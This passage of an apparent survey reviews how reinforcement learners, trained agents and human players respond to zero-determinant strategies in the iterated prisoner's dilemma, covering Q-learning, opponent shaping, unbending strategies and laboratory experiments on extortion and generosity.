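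Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define a version of policy regret in which the alternative strategy can respond to the history of play. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout have low regret by this measure, but their external regret grows every round.

The algorithms from Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues have conditions that exclude the controllers of most interest here. One condition is that a player who ever uses a move must have some chance of using it in every situation. Fair and generous ZD controllers violate this because they never defect after mutual cooperation but do defect at other times. A controller that makes occasional errors could satisfy the condition, but it would sometimes break off cooperation by accident.

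### Learning that moves down the line

The enforced relation applies to all of these learners. Ueda's bound on the total gap, described earlier, holds whether the learner discounts the future, ignores the last round or minimises external regret.

Ueda writes, in the introduction to the paper that proves this bound, that learning by the opponent increases both players' payoffs when the line slopes upward. That is true of a learner that improves its long-run average, but one that minimises external regret can lower both payoffs. If a learner that has always cooperated with the generous controller begins to minimise external regret, its own payoff drops from 3 to 1.89 per round as its regret falls, and the controller's from 3 to 0.78.

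## Trained agents facing a fixed counterpart: what experiments show

The learners in Chen and Zinger's theorem and in Mirani and McAvoy's main simulations have access to the exact long-run payoff of every strategy they consider. Most learning programs have only the moves and payoffs of the rounds they have played, so their estimates are noisy and they learn nothing about moves they never try.

### How a Q-learner learns from play

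Q-learning is one of the simplest methods for learning from experience. For each outcome s of the last round and each possible move m, the program stores a number Q(s, m). It estimates the discounted total that the learner will earn by making that move now and choosing the best moves afterwards. After each round the program corrects the estimate for the move it has just made:

$$Q(s,m)\leftarrow Q(s,m)+\eta\,\big[r+\delta\max_{m'}Q(s',m')-Q(s,m)\big].$$

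Here r is the payoff the learner has just received, s′ is the new outcome, δ is its discount factor and η is its learning rate, which sets how far one round can move an estimate.

By a standard theorem, these estimates converge to the true values if the learner's surroundings follow fixed probabilities, the learner keeps trying every move in every situation, and it lowers its learning rate gradually. A fixed memory-one controller meets the first condition. If the other two also hold, the learner ends up with the best reply for its discount factor, so whether it cooperates depends on the thresholds in the previous section, such as 0.67 against tit-for-tat.

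In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites reported that all their Q-learners learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player but had more difficulty against another Q-learner.

More recently, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, paired a learner that adopts more profitable strategies over time with either tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift as a fixed counterpart, using payoffs of (3, −2, 5, 0). Against tit-for-tat, the learner soon learned to cooperate, and both players' payoffs rose throughout. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it also reached full cooperation, but more slowly, and the fixed player's payoff could fall along the way. By moving from full defection to full cooperation, the learner gains 3 points per round against tit-for-tat but only 0.5 against win-stay, lose-shift.

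Success against tit-for-tat may not carry over to other ZD controllers, because tit-for-tat is the only one with an upward-sloping line that never randomises. Controllers with such lines are always more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects, so if all four of their cooperation probabilities are 0 or 1, they must be (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. Every other controller of this kind sometimes chooses its moves at random, so the learner has to average over many rounds to find out how the controller responds.

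### Too little exploration and too much noise

Suppose a Q-learner with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 starts with all its estimates at zero and always makes the move with the higher estimate. It is in mutual defection with a tit-for-tat player and has just earned 1 by defecting. Its estimate for defecting is now above zero, but its estimate for cooperating, which it has not tried in this state, is still zero, so it defects forever. Cooperating once and then defecting again would have been worth 0 + 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, compared with 10 for constant defection.

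Occasional random moves solve this problem. Initial estimates well above 10 also solve it, because the estimate for defecting then falls with experience until the untried move looks better.

A Q-learner that explores can also escape mutual defection in the (4, 0, 5, 3) game, where gradient ascent gets stuck. Unlike gradient ascent, Q-learning makes a full correction each time a situation occurs, however rare it is. Against the fair controller (1, 0.85, 0.15, 0), however, leaving mutual defection benefits the learner only if δ is above about 0.95. The learner also needs many rounds, because if it cooperates at random in 5% of rounds and otherwise defects, mutual cooperation happens about once in 400 rounds.

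Noise causes a different kind of failure. Against the generous controller (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), a learner with δ = 0.9 loses only 0.3 points of its discounted total by defecting once after mutual cooperation. To detect that loss, the learner has to estimate what happens after it defects. If it then returns to cooperation, its discounted total from that point is 30 when the controller cooperates, which happens three times in ten, and about 26.3 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.2, this variation gives the estimate for defecting a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, which is more than the 0.3-point loss. With a learning rate of 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.12.

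A learner with the higher rate will therefore sometimes defect after mutual cooperation because it overestimates the value of defecting. Each defection gives it new data, which tends to correct the mistake. Underestimating the value of cooperating lasts longer, because a learner that avoids a move gets no data about it. So noise mostly interrupts cooperation, while too little exploration can prevent it permanently.

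Exploration itself reduces payoffs only slightly against this controller. If the learner defects at random in one round out of ten and cooperates in the others, its average payoff is 2.93 and the controller's is 2.86.

Some sampled learners do not keep a separate estimate for each situation. The code for *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013), a study of ZD strategies, includes a learner that keeps one running score for each move. It credits a move with the payoff from the same round plus a chosen share of the next round's payoff.

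That share can determine whether the learner cooperates or defects. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that normally cooperates gains 2 points by defecting once and loses 3 in the next round, so it finds no net gain from defecting only if the share is at least two-thirds. Against the generous controller, it expects to lose 2.1 points in the next round, so the share must be at least 0.95. The rest of the controller's response comes in later rounds, which this learner ignores.

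### Learners trained against many partners

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners that remember two rounds. They used 49 learners and 49 "mentors", which are players with fixed strategies. In each training game, a learner played 20 rounds against a partner drawn from both groups, and all players chose their first move at random. There were seven mentors of each of seven types:

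- tit-for-tat
- generous tit-for-tat, which forgives 30% of defections
- win-stay, lose-shift
- Hold-a-Grudge, which never cooperates again after the other player defects
- Fool-Me-Once, which does the same after a second defection
- two more elaborate versions of tit-for-tat, OmegaTFT and GradualTFT

Su and colleagues introduced eight strategies they label zero-determinant (four extortionate, two generous and two equalizers) only in the evaluation, after training had ended, so the learners could not adapt to them. The only upward-sloping ZD strategy the learners faced in training was tit-for-tat.

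Su and colleagues also changed the payoffs, training with (2, 0, 3, 0.1) to make defection less attractive and evaluating with the conventional (3, 0, 5, 1). The learners had a low discount factor of 0.5. With the training payoffs, a learner facing tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 0.5 to do at least as well from steady cooperation as from alternating between defection and cooperation, so a learner interested only in its own payoff would have been exactly indifferent between the two. With the conventional payoffs and the same discount factor, its best reply to tit-for-tat would have been to alternate.

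The learners in this experiment received 80% of their payoff from each round, plus a bonus of 20% of their average payoff over the game if they scored at least as much as their partner. Against tit-for-tat, the bonus favours cooperation, because steady cooperation raises a learner's average without letting its partner outscore it. The experiment therefore does not show what a purely selfish learner would have done.

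From these runs, Su and colleagues identified a strategy they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It copies the partner's last move, except that it cooperates after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection and forgives a defection in the first round if it cooperated in that round itself. This strategy emerged more often when learners met mentors more often. That is some evidence that fixed reciprocating partners help learners find cooperation, though the mentors were a mixed group and no single controller was steering the learners.

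Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also trained strategies against many opponents, in this case more than 170, with the conventional payoffs. They used evolutionary algorithms and particle swarms, in which many candidate strategies move towards the best ones found so far. One resulting memory-one strategy, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), maintains mutual cooperation but defects again after exploiting a cooperator.

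We can calculate how these two strategies would score in a long game against two of the controllers from earlier sections. The extortionate controller is Press and Dyson's slope-3 example, which Su and colleagues included in their evaluation as ZDExtort3. Each pair lists the learner's payoff first.

| Learner's strategy | Against extortionate (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | Against generous (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) |
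|---|---|---|
| Memory-two bilateral reciprocity | 1.51, 2.52 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Harper and colleagues' memory-one strategy | 1.30, 1.91 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Best possible reply | 1.91, 3.73 | 3.00, 3.00 |

Neither strategy is the best reply to the extortioner, because training rewarded good results against the whole group of opponents. Both still reach mutual cooperation with the generous controller, because they keep cooperating once mutual cooperation begins and sometimes cooperate before that. A generous controller can therefore succeed with partners that have never adapted to it, provided they have learned to reciprocate with other opponents.

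### Controllers that learn to extort

In the experiments so far, people chose the controller's strategy. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, let a program find it. Their "naive" learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and treats the other player as part of its surroundings, much like the learner in this report. The other program maximises its total payoff over the whole time the naive learner is learning, so it benefits from influencing how that learner changes.

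In the first experiments, both players use memory-one strategies with an extra probability for the opening move, and the payoffs are (1, −1, 2, 0). This is a donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1, so it satisfies Chen and Zinger's condition on S + T. The naive learner takes gradient steps on its exact discounted payoff. The other player computes how changing its own strategy would alter all of the learner's steps.

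The trained agent learned to extort the learner. Even when it started from constant defection, it moved to a strategy that led the learner to cooperate on unequal terms. Meulemans and colleagues then looked for the extortionate zero-determinant strategy closest to each of the 64 strategies that training had produced. These matches were much closer than those for 64 random strategies.

Random strategies are a weak baseline, because any strategy that usually continues mutual cooperation and rarely forgives would resemble extortion more than random strategies do. The program was also unlikely to match extortion exactly, because it used a discount factor of 0.999 and counted its earnings during the learning period, whereas Press and Dyson's extortioner maximises only what it earns once the learner has finished learning.

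Meulemans and colleagues also ran a test closer to the controller's situation. They trained two programs against each other with LOLA, an earlier method that looks ahead to the other player's next learning steps. They then fixed one strategy from a run with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained new naive learners against it from random starting strategies. Across 64 runs, the fixed strategy extorted the learners into cooperating on unequal terms. A fixed strategy can therefore steer this kind of learner, at least when the learner has exact gradients.

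But the players do not reach mutual cooperation, which would give each of them 1 in this game. A slope-3 extortioner earns at best 9/7 (1.29) and leaves the learner 3/7 (0.43). A controller that optimises its own score against naive learners has no incentive to choose a fair or generous line, so anyone who wants mutual cooperation has to build that aim into the controller.

### Strategies that react to the learning

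The second set of experiments uses sampled play and a different kind of controller, a recurrent neural network that remembers all the earlier games in its sequence with the same learner. The naive learner is a neural network that remembers only the current game. Each sequence has 20 stages, each with 16 parallel games of 10 rounds. The learner updates its strategy after each stage, so it learns from 3,200 rounds per sequence. Training the controller took 3,000 iterations with 128 sequences each, or about 1.2 billion rounds.

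The trained controller seldom defected early on and exploited the learner towards the end. This makes sense for a player maximising its total payoff over a limited period, since late defections leave the learner little time to respond. Although the network's weights no longer change, this controller is not fixed in the sense used here, because its probability of cooperating depends on the whole history, including signs of how far the learner has progressed. The controller in the first set of experiments plays the same memory-one strategy throughout.

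An earlier method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), learned ZD-like extortion against naive learners in 2022. But in Meulemans and colleagues' sampled version of the game, a controller trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less. They attribute this to how the rule credits moves. Each move by the controller directly affects one of the 16 current games, but it also enters the learner's next update, which affects all 16 later games. The M-FOS rule gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to the later ones. Both tests used the same kind of learner, so this failure comes from how the controller learned.

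The same approach worked in a small video game in which two players harvest apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing. The controller got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The learners also earned more than they did with controllers trained by other methods, although the players shared the work unevenly.

### Enforcing a line when the game changes

Stochastic games model interactions in which the payoffs depend on a state that can change from round to round. McAvoy and colleagues prove a condition under which a controller can still enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs, and they build a program that finds a strategy that does this from experience.

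Let g(s, x, y) be the gap in the intended relation when the state is s, the controller plays x and the learner plays y. For equal payoffs, the gap is the controller's payoff minus the learner's. Let λ be the probability that the game continues after each round. The controller enforces the relation, in expectation, if there is a function ψ of the state and its own move that satisfies

$$g(s,x,y)=\psi(s,x)-\lambda\,\mathbb E[\psi(s',x')]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[\psi(s_0,x_0)]$$

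for every state and every pair of moves. Here s′ and x′ are the next state and the controller's next move, and s₀ and x₀ are the first ones.

The proof works like Ueda's argument for the ordinary repeated game. When round t is weighted by (1 − λ)λᵗ, counting from zero, and all the rounds are summed, the next-round term in each equation cancels the first term of the following equation. Only the initial value of ψ remains, and the last term cancels it. The expected weighted gap is therefore zero, whatever the learner does. In the ordinary repeated game without discounting, ψ is −1/φ when the controller cooperates and 0 when it defects.

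The program, which McAvoy and colleagues call an enforcer, has one neural network for its strategy and another for ψ. After each round it adjusts both to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation, not to maximise its payoff.

They first trained it to make the two players' payoffs equal, using the conventional payoff values and λ = 0.99, against 100 random opponents in succession, none of which learned. The possible payoff pairs shrank from a broad region to a narrow band between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and the strategy resembled tit-for-tat. The band could not shrink to a line because Dimou and McAvoy's result rules out exactly equal payoffs in a game that may end.

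The enforcer did equally well in a game with two states, in which a coin is either blue or red. One player is blue and the other is red. A player who takes a coin of either colour gains 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. Averaged over the two states, the payoffs (R, S, T, P) are (0.5, −0.25, 0.75, 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma in which S + T is halfway between 2P and 2R.

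The enforcer does not always need to hold payoffs to an exact line. In a game with two levels of cooperation, McAvoy and colleagues targeted a generous relation that no strategy can enforce. The resulting strategy allowed a two-dimensional region of payoffs, but the learner's best reply still led to the best outcome for both players. They note that a line gives better control while the learner is still improving, which matters if the interaction may stop early.

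They then paired the enforcer with an actual learner, trained by policy gradient on sampled play. In this game, single rounds with the conventional payoffs alternate with stretches of rounds in which no action earns points, so the enforcer has to carry its response across the empty rounds. Averaged over 100 runs, both players' payoffs rose, but some runs quickly reached the best outcome while others stayed at low payoffs.

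McAvoy and colleagues attribute the poor runs to the learner. They show the payoffs that the enforcer's strategy allowed after 100 episodes in one good run and one poor run. In both, the learner could raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's too. So they found the same gap between incentives and outcomes as Mirani and McAvoy did with exact gradients.

However, the enforcer was not fixed in these runs. It started with a random strategy and kept learning while the learner adapted to it. Most random strategies reward defection, so some learners may have moved close to constant defection before the incentives changed, then stalled on the kind of plateau described earlier. A controller that plays its final strategy from the first round would at least avoid this early misdirection. McAvoy and colleagues do not report how often the learner would succeed against one.

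### When both players keep learning

If the other player also adapts, the payoff from each of the learner's strategies changes as it learns, and the outcome can depend on the starting strategies. Yuma Fujimoto and Kunihiko Kaneko found this for two players who both adjust memory-one strategies to raise their own payoffs. Some starting strategies led to mutual cooperation, others to mutual defection or to lasting exploitation of one player by the other.

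Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two Q-learning players that use the same table of estimates, remember one round and begin by always defecting. They prove that the players learn to cooperate in three steps if the initial estimates for cooperation are high enough, within certain limits.

1. Constant defection lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual defection until it falls below the untried estimate for cooperating. The players then start to cooperate after mutual defection.
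2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so play swings between the two outcomes. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls in turn.
3. Once that estimate drops below the one for cooperating, they continue to cooperate. They have learned win-stay, lose-shift.

With other initial estimates, the learners can keep defecting. The proof also requires a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P). This ratio is 1 with the conventional payoffs, so no discount factor below 1 meets this condition.

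The learner's initial estimates matter much less against a fixed controller than in self-play, where learning has several stable end points even with thorough exploration. Against a fixed controller, the estimates affect which moves the learner tries first, but a learner that explores enough settles on the best reply whatever estimates it started with.

Meulemans and colleagues' programs also behaved differently once their counterparts could adapt. Two programs that had learned to extort naive learners stopped extorting and began to cooperate when they trained against each other. Programs that trained only with their own kind, and never with naive learners, ended in mutual defection.

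### Where direct evidence is missing

A direct test of steering needs a counterpart that never changes, an upward-sloping ZD strategy and a learner that estimates payoffs from play. Most of the experiments lack at least one of these.

| Experiment | Is the counterpart fixed? | Does it play an upward-sloping ZD strategy? | Does the learner estimate payoffs from play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandholm and Crites, against tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
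| Hao and colleagues' four games | Yes | In one game | Yes |
| Su and colleagues' training | Mentors only | One mentor type in seven | Yes |
| Meulemans and colleagues, fixed LOLA strategy | Yes | It extorts, but they did not measure how close it is | No, exact gradients |
| Meulemans and colleagues, network with long memory | No | No | Yes |
| McAvoy and colleagues, policy-gradient learner | No, still learning | Approximately, after training | Yes |

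Tit-for-tat passes on all three counts, but it never randomises. The table's only direct evidence on ZD controllers that do randomise is the one game in which Hao and colleagues used the fair strategy (1, 0.2, 0.8, 0). None of these experiments pairs a sampled learner with a fixed generous ZD strategy, although generous strategies have the strongest theoretical case for reaching mutual cooperation after a bad start. A useful test would vary the learner's starting point, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate separately, and count how many runs reach mutual cooperation.

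None of these experiments trained a language model either. A language model has already learned about tit-for-tat and the prisoner's dilemma from its training text before the first round, so it does not start from random probabilities or a blank table. It can also base its moves on the whole history of play. These differences could make steering easier or harder, and the results for small learners do not show which.

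## Learners that refuse: theory of mind, unbending strategies and people

The learners discussed so far differ in what they maximise and how they search, but nearly all of them treat the controller's strategy as fixed. A learner that thinks the controller might change can accept a lower payoff for a while in the hope that the controller will adopt a strategy that is better for the learner. People who play against ZD programs often withhold cooperation that would raise their payoff, though not necessarily for this reason.

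### Extortion as an ultimatum

Press and Dyson argue that extortion puts a learner in an ultimatum game if the learner has a theory of mind, meaning that it believes the controller can change strategy. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing.

Against Press and Dyson's slope-3 extortioner, a learner that always defects earns 0.91 less per round than one that always cooperates, and the controller earns 2.73 less. If the controller responds by switching to a fair strategy, both can earn 3 per round, which is 1.09 more than the learner would get by always cooperating with the extortioner. About 100 rounds of fair play then make up for what the learner lost by defecting for 120 rounds. If the learner puts the chance of a switch at only one in four, the fair play has to last 400 rounds for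 those 120 rounds of defecting to break even on average.

If the controller never changes its strategy, refusing doesn't lead to fair play and the learner loses 0.91 per round. Press and Dyson call resistance futile in that case. They advise a controller that suspects the learner has a theory of mind to stay engaged, watch for signs of refusal and perhaps lower its slope, possibly to 1. A controller that follows this advice no longer has a fixed strategy.

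Refusal makes much less sense against a fair or generous controller. With the conventional payoffs, no upward-sloping line gives the learner more than 3, and these controllers already offer 3. A learner could gain by refusing only if that pushed the controller into tolerating exploitation.

Two players who know about ZD strategies could also negotiate. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a 2012 exchange on the website Edge, Press describes a treaty in which each player uses an equalizer to hold the other's score at the mutual-cooperation value. If one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither can gain by breaking the treaty, because neither can raise its own score. The treaty does require both players to be able to change their strategies.

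### Telling a fixed controller from a stubborn one

A controller that will never change its strategy and one that is only holding out for a while play identically until the second gives in. Until then, even a learner that knew the controller's four current probabilities exactly could not tell which kind it faced. A controller that can change also has a reason to hide this, because a learner that believes the controller is fixed should accept its terms.

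The learner sees only moves, so it doesn't know the probabilities either. Knight and colleagues note that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between those probabilities.

Refusing by always defecting makes the problem worse. Extortionate and fair controllers both defect after every round of mutual defection. Once play has settled into mutual defection, a learner that keeps defecting could not tell if the extortioner became fair, so it could keep defecting forever even after the change.

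The learner has to cooperate sometimes to notice the concession. After a single cooperative move from mutual defection, the slope-3 extortioner cooperates with probability 0.27, and the fair strategy (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) with probability 0.5. The learner would need roughly 45 such trials to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way. It can tell them apart faster by continuing to cooperate, because the extortioner has less than a 5% chance of keeping up mutual cooperation for 18 rounds.

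### Unbending strategies

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, turn the situation around. They fix the strategy of the player facing extortion and let the extortioner adjust its own. A memory-one strategy is unbending if it meets two conditions against every extortionate ZD strategy:

1. Neither player's payoff depends on φ, so the extortioner cannot improve its result by reacting more or less strongly.
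2. The extortioner's payoff falls as its slope χ rises.

With the conventional payoffs, every ZD strategy with a baseline above P and a slope above 1 is unbending, including all generous ones. When a generous player meets an extortioner, each enforces its own line, so the payoffs must lie where the two lines cross. If ψ is the generous player's slope, the extortioner earns

$$P+\frac{\chi(\psi-1)(R-P)}{\chi\psi-1}.$$

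The next table compares a learner that always cooperates with one that plays the generous strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), for which ψ = 2. The extortioner's score comes first in each pair.

| Extortioner's slope χ | Learner always cooperates | Learner plays the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.50, 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
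| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

An extortioner gains by being greedy against an unconditional cooperator. Against the generous strategy, it gains by lowering its slope, χ, and if it keeps doing so it ends at χ = 1, where both players earn 3. The extortioner has then become the learner, steered by the unbending player.

All of this depends on the extortioner adjusting its strategy. If it stays at slope 3, the generous player earns 1.40 per round instead of the 1.91 it would earn by always cooperating, and this loss continues indefinitely. Refusing with an unbending strategy loses less than refusing by always defecting, but neither can make a fixed extortioner change.

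The unbending family also includes strategies outside the ZD class, such as the memory-one strategy (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12) that Harper and colleagues trained. An extortioner earns 2.00 against it at slope 2 and 1.91 at slope 3. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only when S + T is less than 2P. In such games an extortioner can even score less than its opponent. With payoffs (1, −3, 2, 0), a slope-2 extortioner averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. Both do worse than the 0 they would get from mutual defection, and the extortioner loses about twice as much because its slope is 2.

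Strategies of this second kind do not always steer a learner to full cooperation. In a companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu study a learner in the donation game whose probability of cooperating depends only on the other player's last move. This learner always ends up cooperating fully against an unbending ZD strategy, but against some of the others, the result depends on its initial strategy.

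For example, with benefit 4 and cost 1, the strategy (1, 0.75, 0, 0.31) is unbending. If a learner never cooperates after a defection and cooperates less than one time in seven after cooperation, it gains by cooperating even less and ends up always defecting. Each round, it then earns 2.22 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the unbending player loses 0.56.

Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds, and report that the unbending player can still enforce fairness if it stays partly unbending. They caution that, in practice, a player may not recognise extortion in time or may give up its resistance too early.

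### The first experiment with people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested computer-run ZD strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Germany in late 2013. Each student played 60 rounds against one program, for the conventional payoffs at 10 cents a point. The instructions did not state the number of rounds or whether the opponent was a person or a computer.

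| Program | Slope χ | Strategy | Students | Program's best possible score | Program's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | (0.69, 0, 0.54, 0) | 16 | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | (0.86, 0, 0.79, 0) | 14 | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | (1, 0.08, 1, 0.15) | 14 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | (1, 0.18, 1, 0.36) | 16 | 3.00 | 2.37 |

The payoffs stayed reasonably close to the enforced lines, and the extortionate programs outscored their opponents. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with generous programs in 67.7% of rounds and with extortionate programs in only 34.2%. Judging from their average earnings, students scored about 1.3 points per round against strong extortion and 2.8 against strong generosity.

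Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Their cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, but this increase was not statistically significant. A third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in thirty of those playing against generous ones.

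Money does not explain the difference, because at equal slopes a player has slightly less to gain from cooperating with a generous program than with an extortioner. Students who withheld cooperation from the strong extortioner gave up about 1.1 cents for every 2.9 cents the program lost, a ratio similar to those in experiments where people pay to punish others.

According to the Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*, such punishment would probably make a real extortioner give in, but the programs were unable to give in.

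### Fairness or habit

A dislike of unequal outcomes would explain why people resisted extortion in particular. Suppose a learner subtracts α points from its payoff for each point by which it trails the controller. On an extortionate line with slope 3, the controller gains three points for each point the learner gains, so the learner falls two points further behind. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if α is below 1/2. For a line with slope χ, the limit is 1/(χ − 1), which is 2 for the mild extortioner. On a fair or generous line the learner never trails, so this dislike does not weaken its incentive to cooperate.

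McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested this kind of explanation on the 2013 data. In the two strong treatments, cooperation was 31.3% over the first three rounds. Over the last three, it was 85.4% with the generous program but 33.3% with the extortioner.

They then simulated two learners. One accepted any change that raised its own payoff. The other aimed for a higher joint payoff when the two players' scores were close, and for a smaller gap when they were far apart. Only the second reproduced people's failure to cooperate fully with the extortioner.

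A simpler habit could produce much of the same difference. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time if the program had cooperated in the previous round and 22.0% of the time otherwise. A player that followed these two percentages, without learning or caring about fairness, would in the long run cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the two extortioners and 63% with the two generous programs, close to the observed 34% and 68%.

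The percentages pool students from all four treatments, so this calculation partly builds in the difference it is meant to explain. It also does not account for the steady rise in cooperation under generosity. Still, it means that students may have withheld cooperation without deliberately rejecting an unfair offer or trying to change the controller's mind. However, more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

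### Longer games and known programs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few for people to learn how a randomising program responds, and that people's beliefs about their opponent mattered. They tested the same two slope-3 strategies on 256 students in China, using the conventional payoffs. Each of eight groups of 32 faced one of the strategies for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, after which the game ended with probability 0.1 per round. The researchers told half the students that they would play "a fixed computer program" and the other half "a fixed opponent".

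| Rounds | Description of the opponent | Which program scored more | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Opponent | Generous | Higher with generosity |
| 60 | Computer program | No significant difference | Higher with generosity |
| 500 | Opponent | Generous, by a wider margin | Higher with generosity |
| 500 | Computer program | Extortionate, 2.94 to 2.26 | No significant difference, 68% and 65% |

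The two experiments do not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues got the same result under conditions like those in Germany. Extortion came out ahead only when the game was long and people knew they were playing a program. Cooperation then rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When people did not know, cooperation fell over the 500 rounds, so a longer game alone made things worse for the extortioner.

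When people in this experiment knew they faced a computer, the difference in cooperation disappeared only in the long game. In the 60-round game, people who knew still cooperated significantly less with the extortioner. McAvoy and colleagues cite the experiment for the broader claim that the difference disappears once people know.

The pattern fits the ultimatum reading, in which people who think they face a person may hold out for better terms, while those who know they face a fixed program have no reason to. It fits equally well with the explanation Wang and colleagues discuss, that people do not expect fairness from a machine. The experiment cannot separate the two because the description changed both whether the opponent seemed human and whether it seemed able to change. Both versions used the word "fixed", but "a fixed opponent" could just mean the same opponent throughout.

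A higher score for the extortioner also doesn't show that it steered people to mutual cooperation. In the long game with a known program, each pair earned about 4.6 points per round under extortion and 5.0 under generosity, out of a possible 6, if we estimate people's scores from the enforced lines. Even the generous program fell well short of establishing mutual cooperation. In the last 100 rounds, people cooperated with it 72% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so some were still cooperating far less than others after 400 rounds.

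de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, repeated the comparison online with the same slope-3 strategies. Their 321 participants believed they were playing other people for 20 rounds, with 2 points added to each conventional payoff. Points bought tickets in a $30 lottery. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher with the generous program. When its animated face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, people cooperated more than when it showed the reverse. The same expressions made no significant difference for the extortioner.

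### When people do the extorting

In other experiments, people played against people, so neither side had a fixed strategy. These experiments provide evidence on whether refusal works when the other player can change strategy.

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired 102 students for 49 rounds, with the conventional payoffs worth 10 cents a point. Fifteen pairs had no prize for beating the partner. In 18 pairs, one chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in another 18 pairs either player could.

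Cooperation was 55% without the bonus and 35% in both groups with it. Becks and Milinski identified players whose results resembled extortion, though they caution that this behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. Partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds. They earned less from the game alone than the generous-looking players in the group without a bonus, but more once the bonus was included. Refusal can therefore fail even against someone who is free to change, if that person has an outside reason to hold firm.

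Unequal power can have a similar effect. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one member of each group the power to replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1, while the other players with this power earned 22.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. In their other games, attempts to extort only made cooperation break down.

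### What people's behaviour says about payoff-maximising programs

The enforced-line results also apply to programs, because the proof makes no assumption about who the learner is. People who knew nothing about ZD strategies produced payoffs near the predicted lines, even within 60 rounds.

The cooperation rates do not carry over in the same way. A program that maximises only its own long-run payoff has no dislike of inequality and no reason to punish, so people's resistance to extortion is not evidence that the program would resist or that it would reach full cooperation. Full cooperation still depends on the program's search, its exploration and the other conditions in earlier sections.

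People are also poor proxies for optimisers when fairness is not an issue. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) told participants that their computer opponent would cooperate until they defected, then defect for the rest of the game. Only 1–2% always made the choices theory predicts, and only 3–5% did so at least 95% of the time. Incomplete cooperation with a known generous program may therefore reflect difficulty working out the best reply as much as unwillingness to play it.

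A program could still refuse if its objective included the gap between the two scores, or if it tried to influence how its counterpart learns, as some of the trained agents in the previous section did. Whether the second kind of program refuses depends on whether it has evidence that the controller will not change. The experiments with people do not test this cleanly. In a better experiment, every participant would be told that the opponent is a program, but only half would be told that its strategy can never change. The experiment should also include slopes close to 1, which give the learner the most to gain from cooperating, because the lowest slope in the experiments with ZD programs was 1.5.
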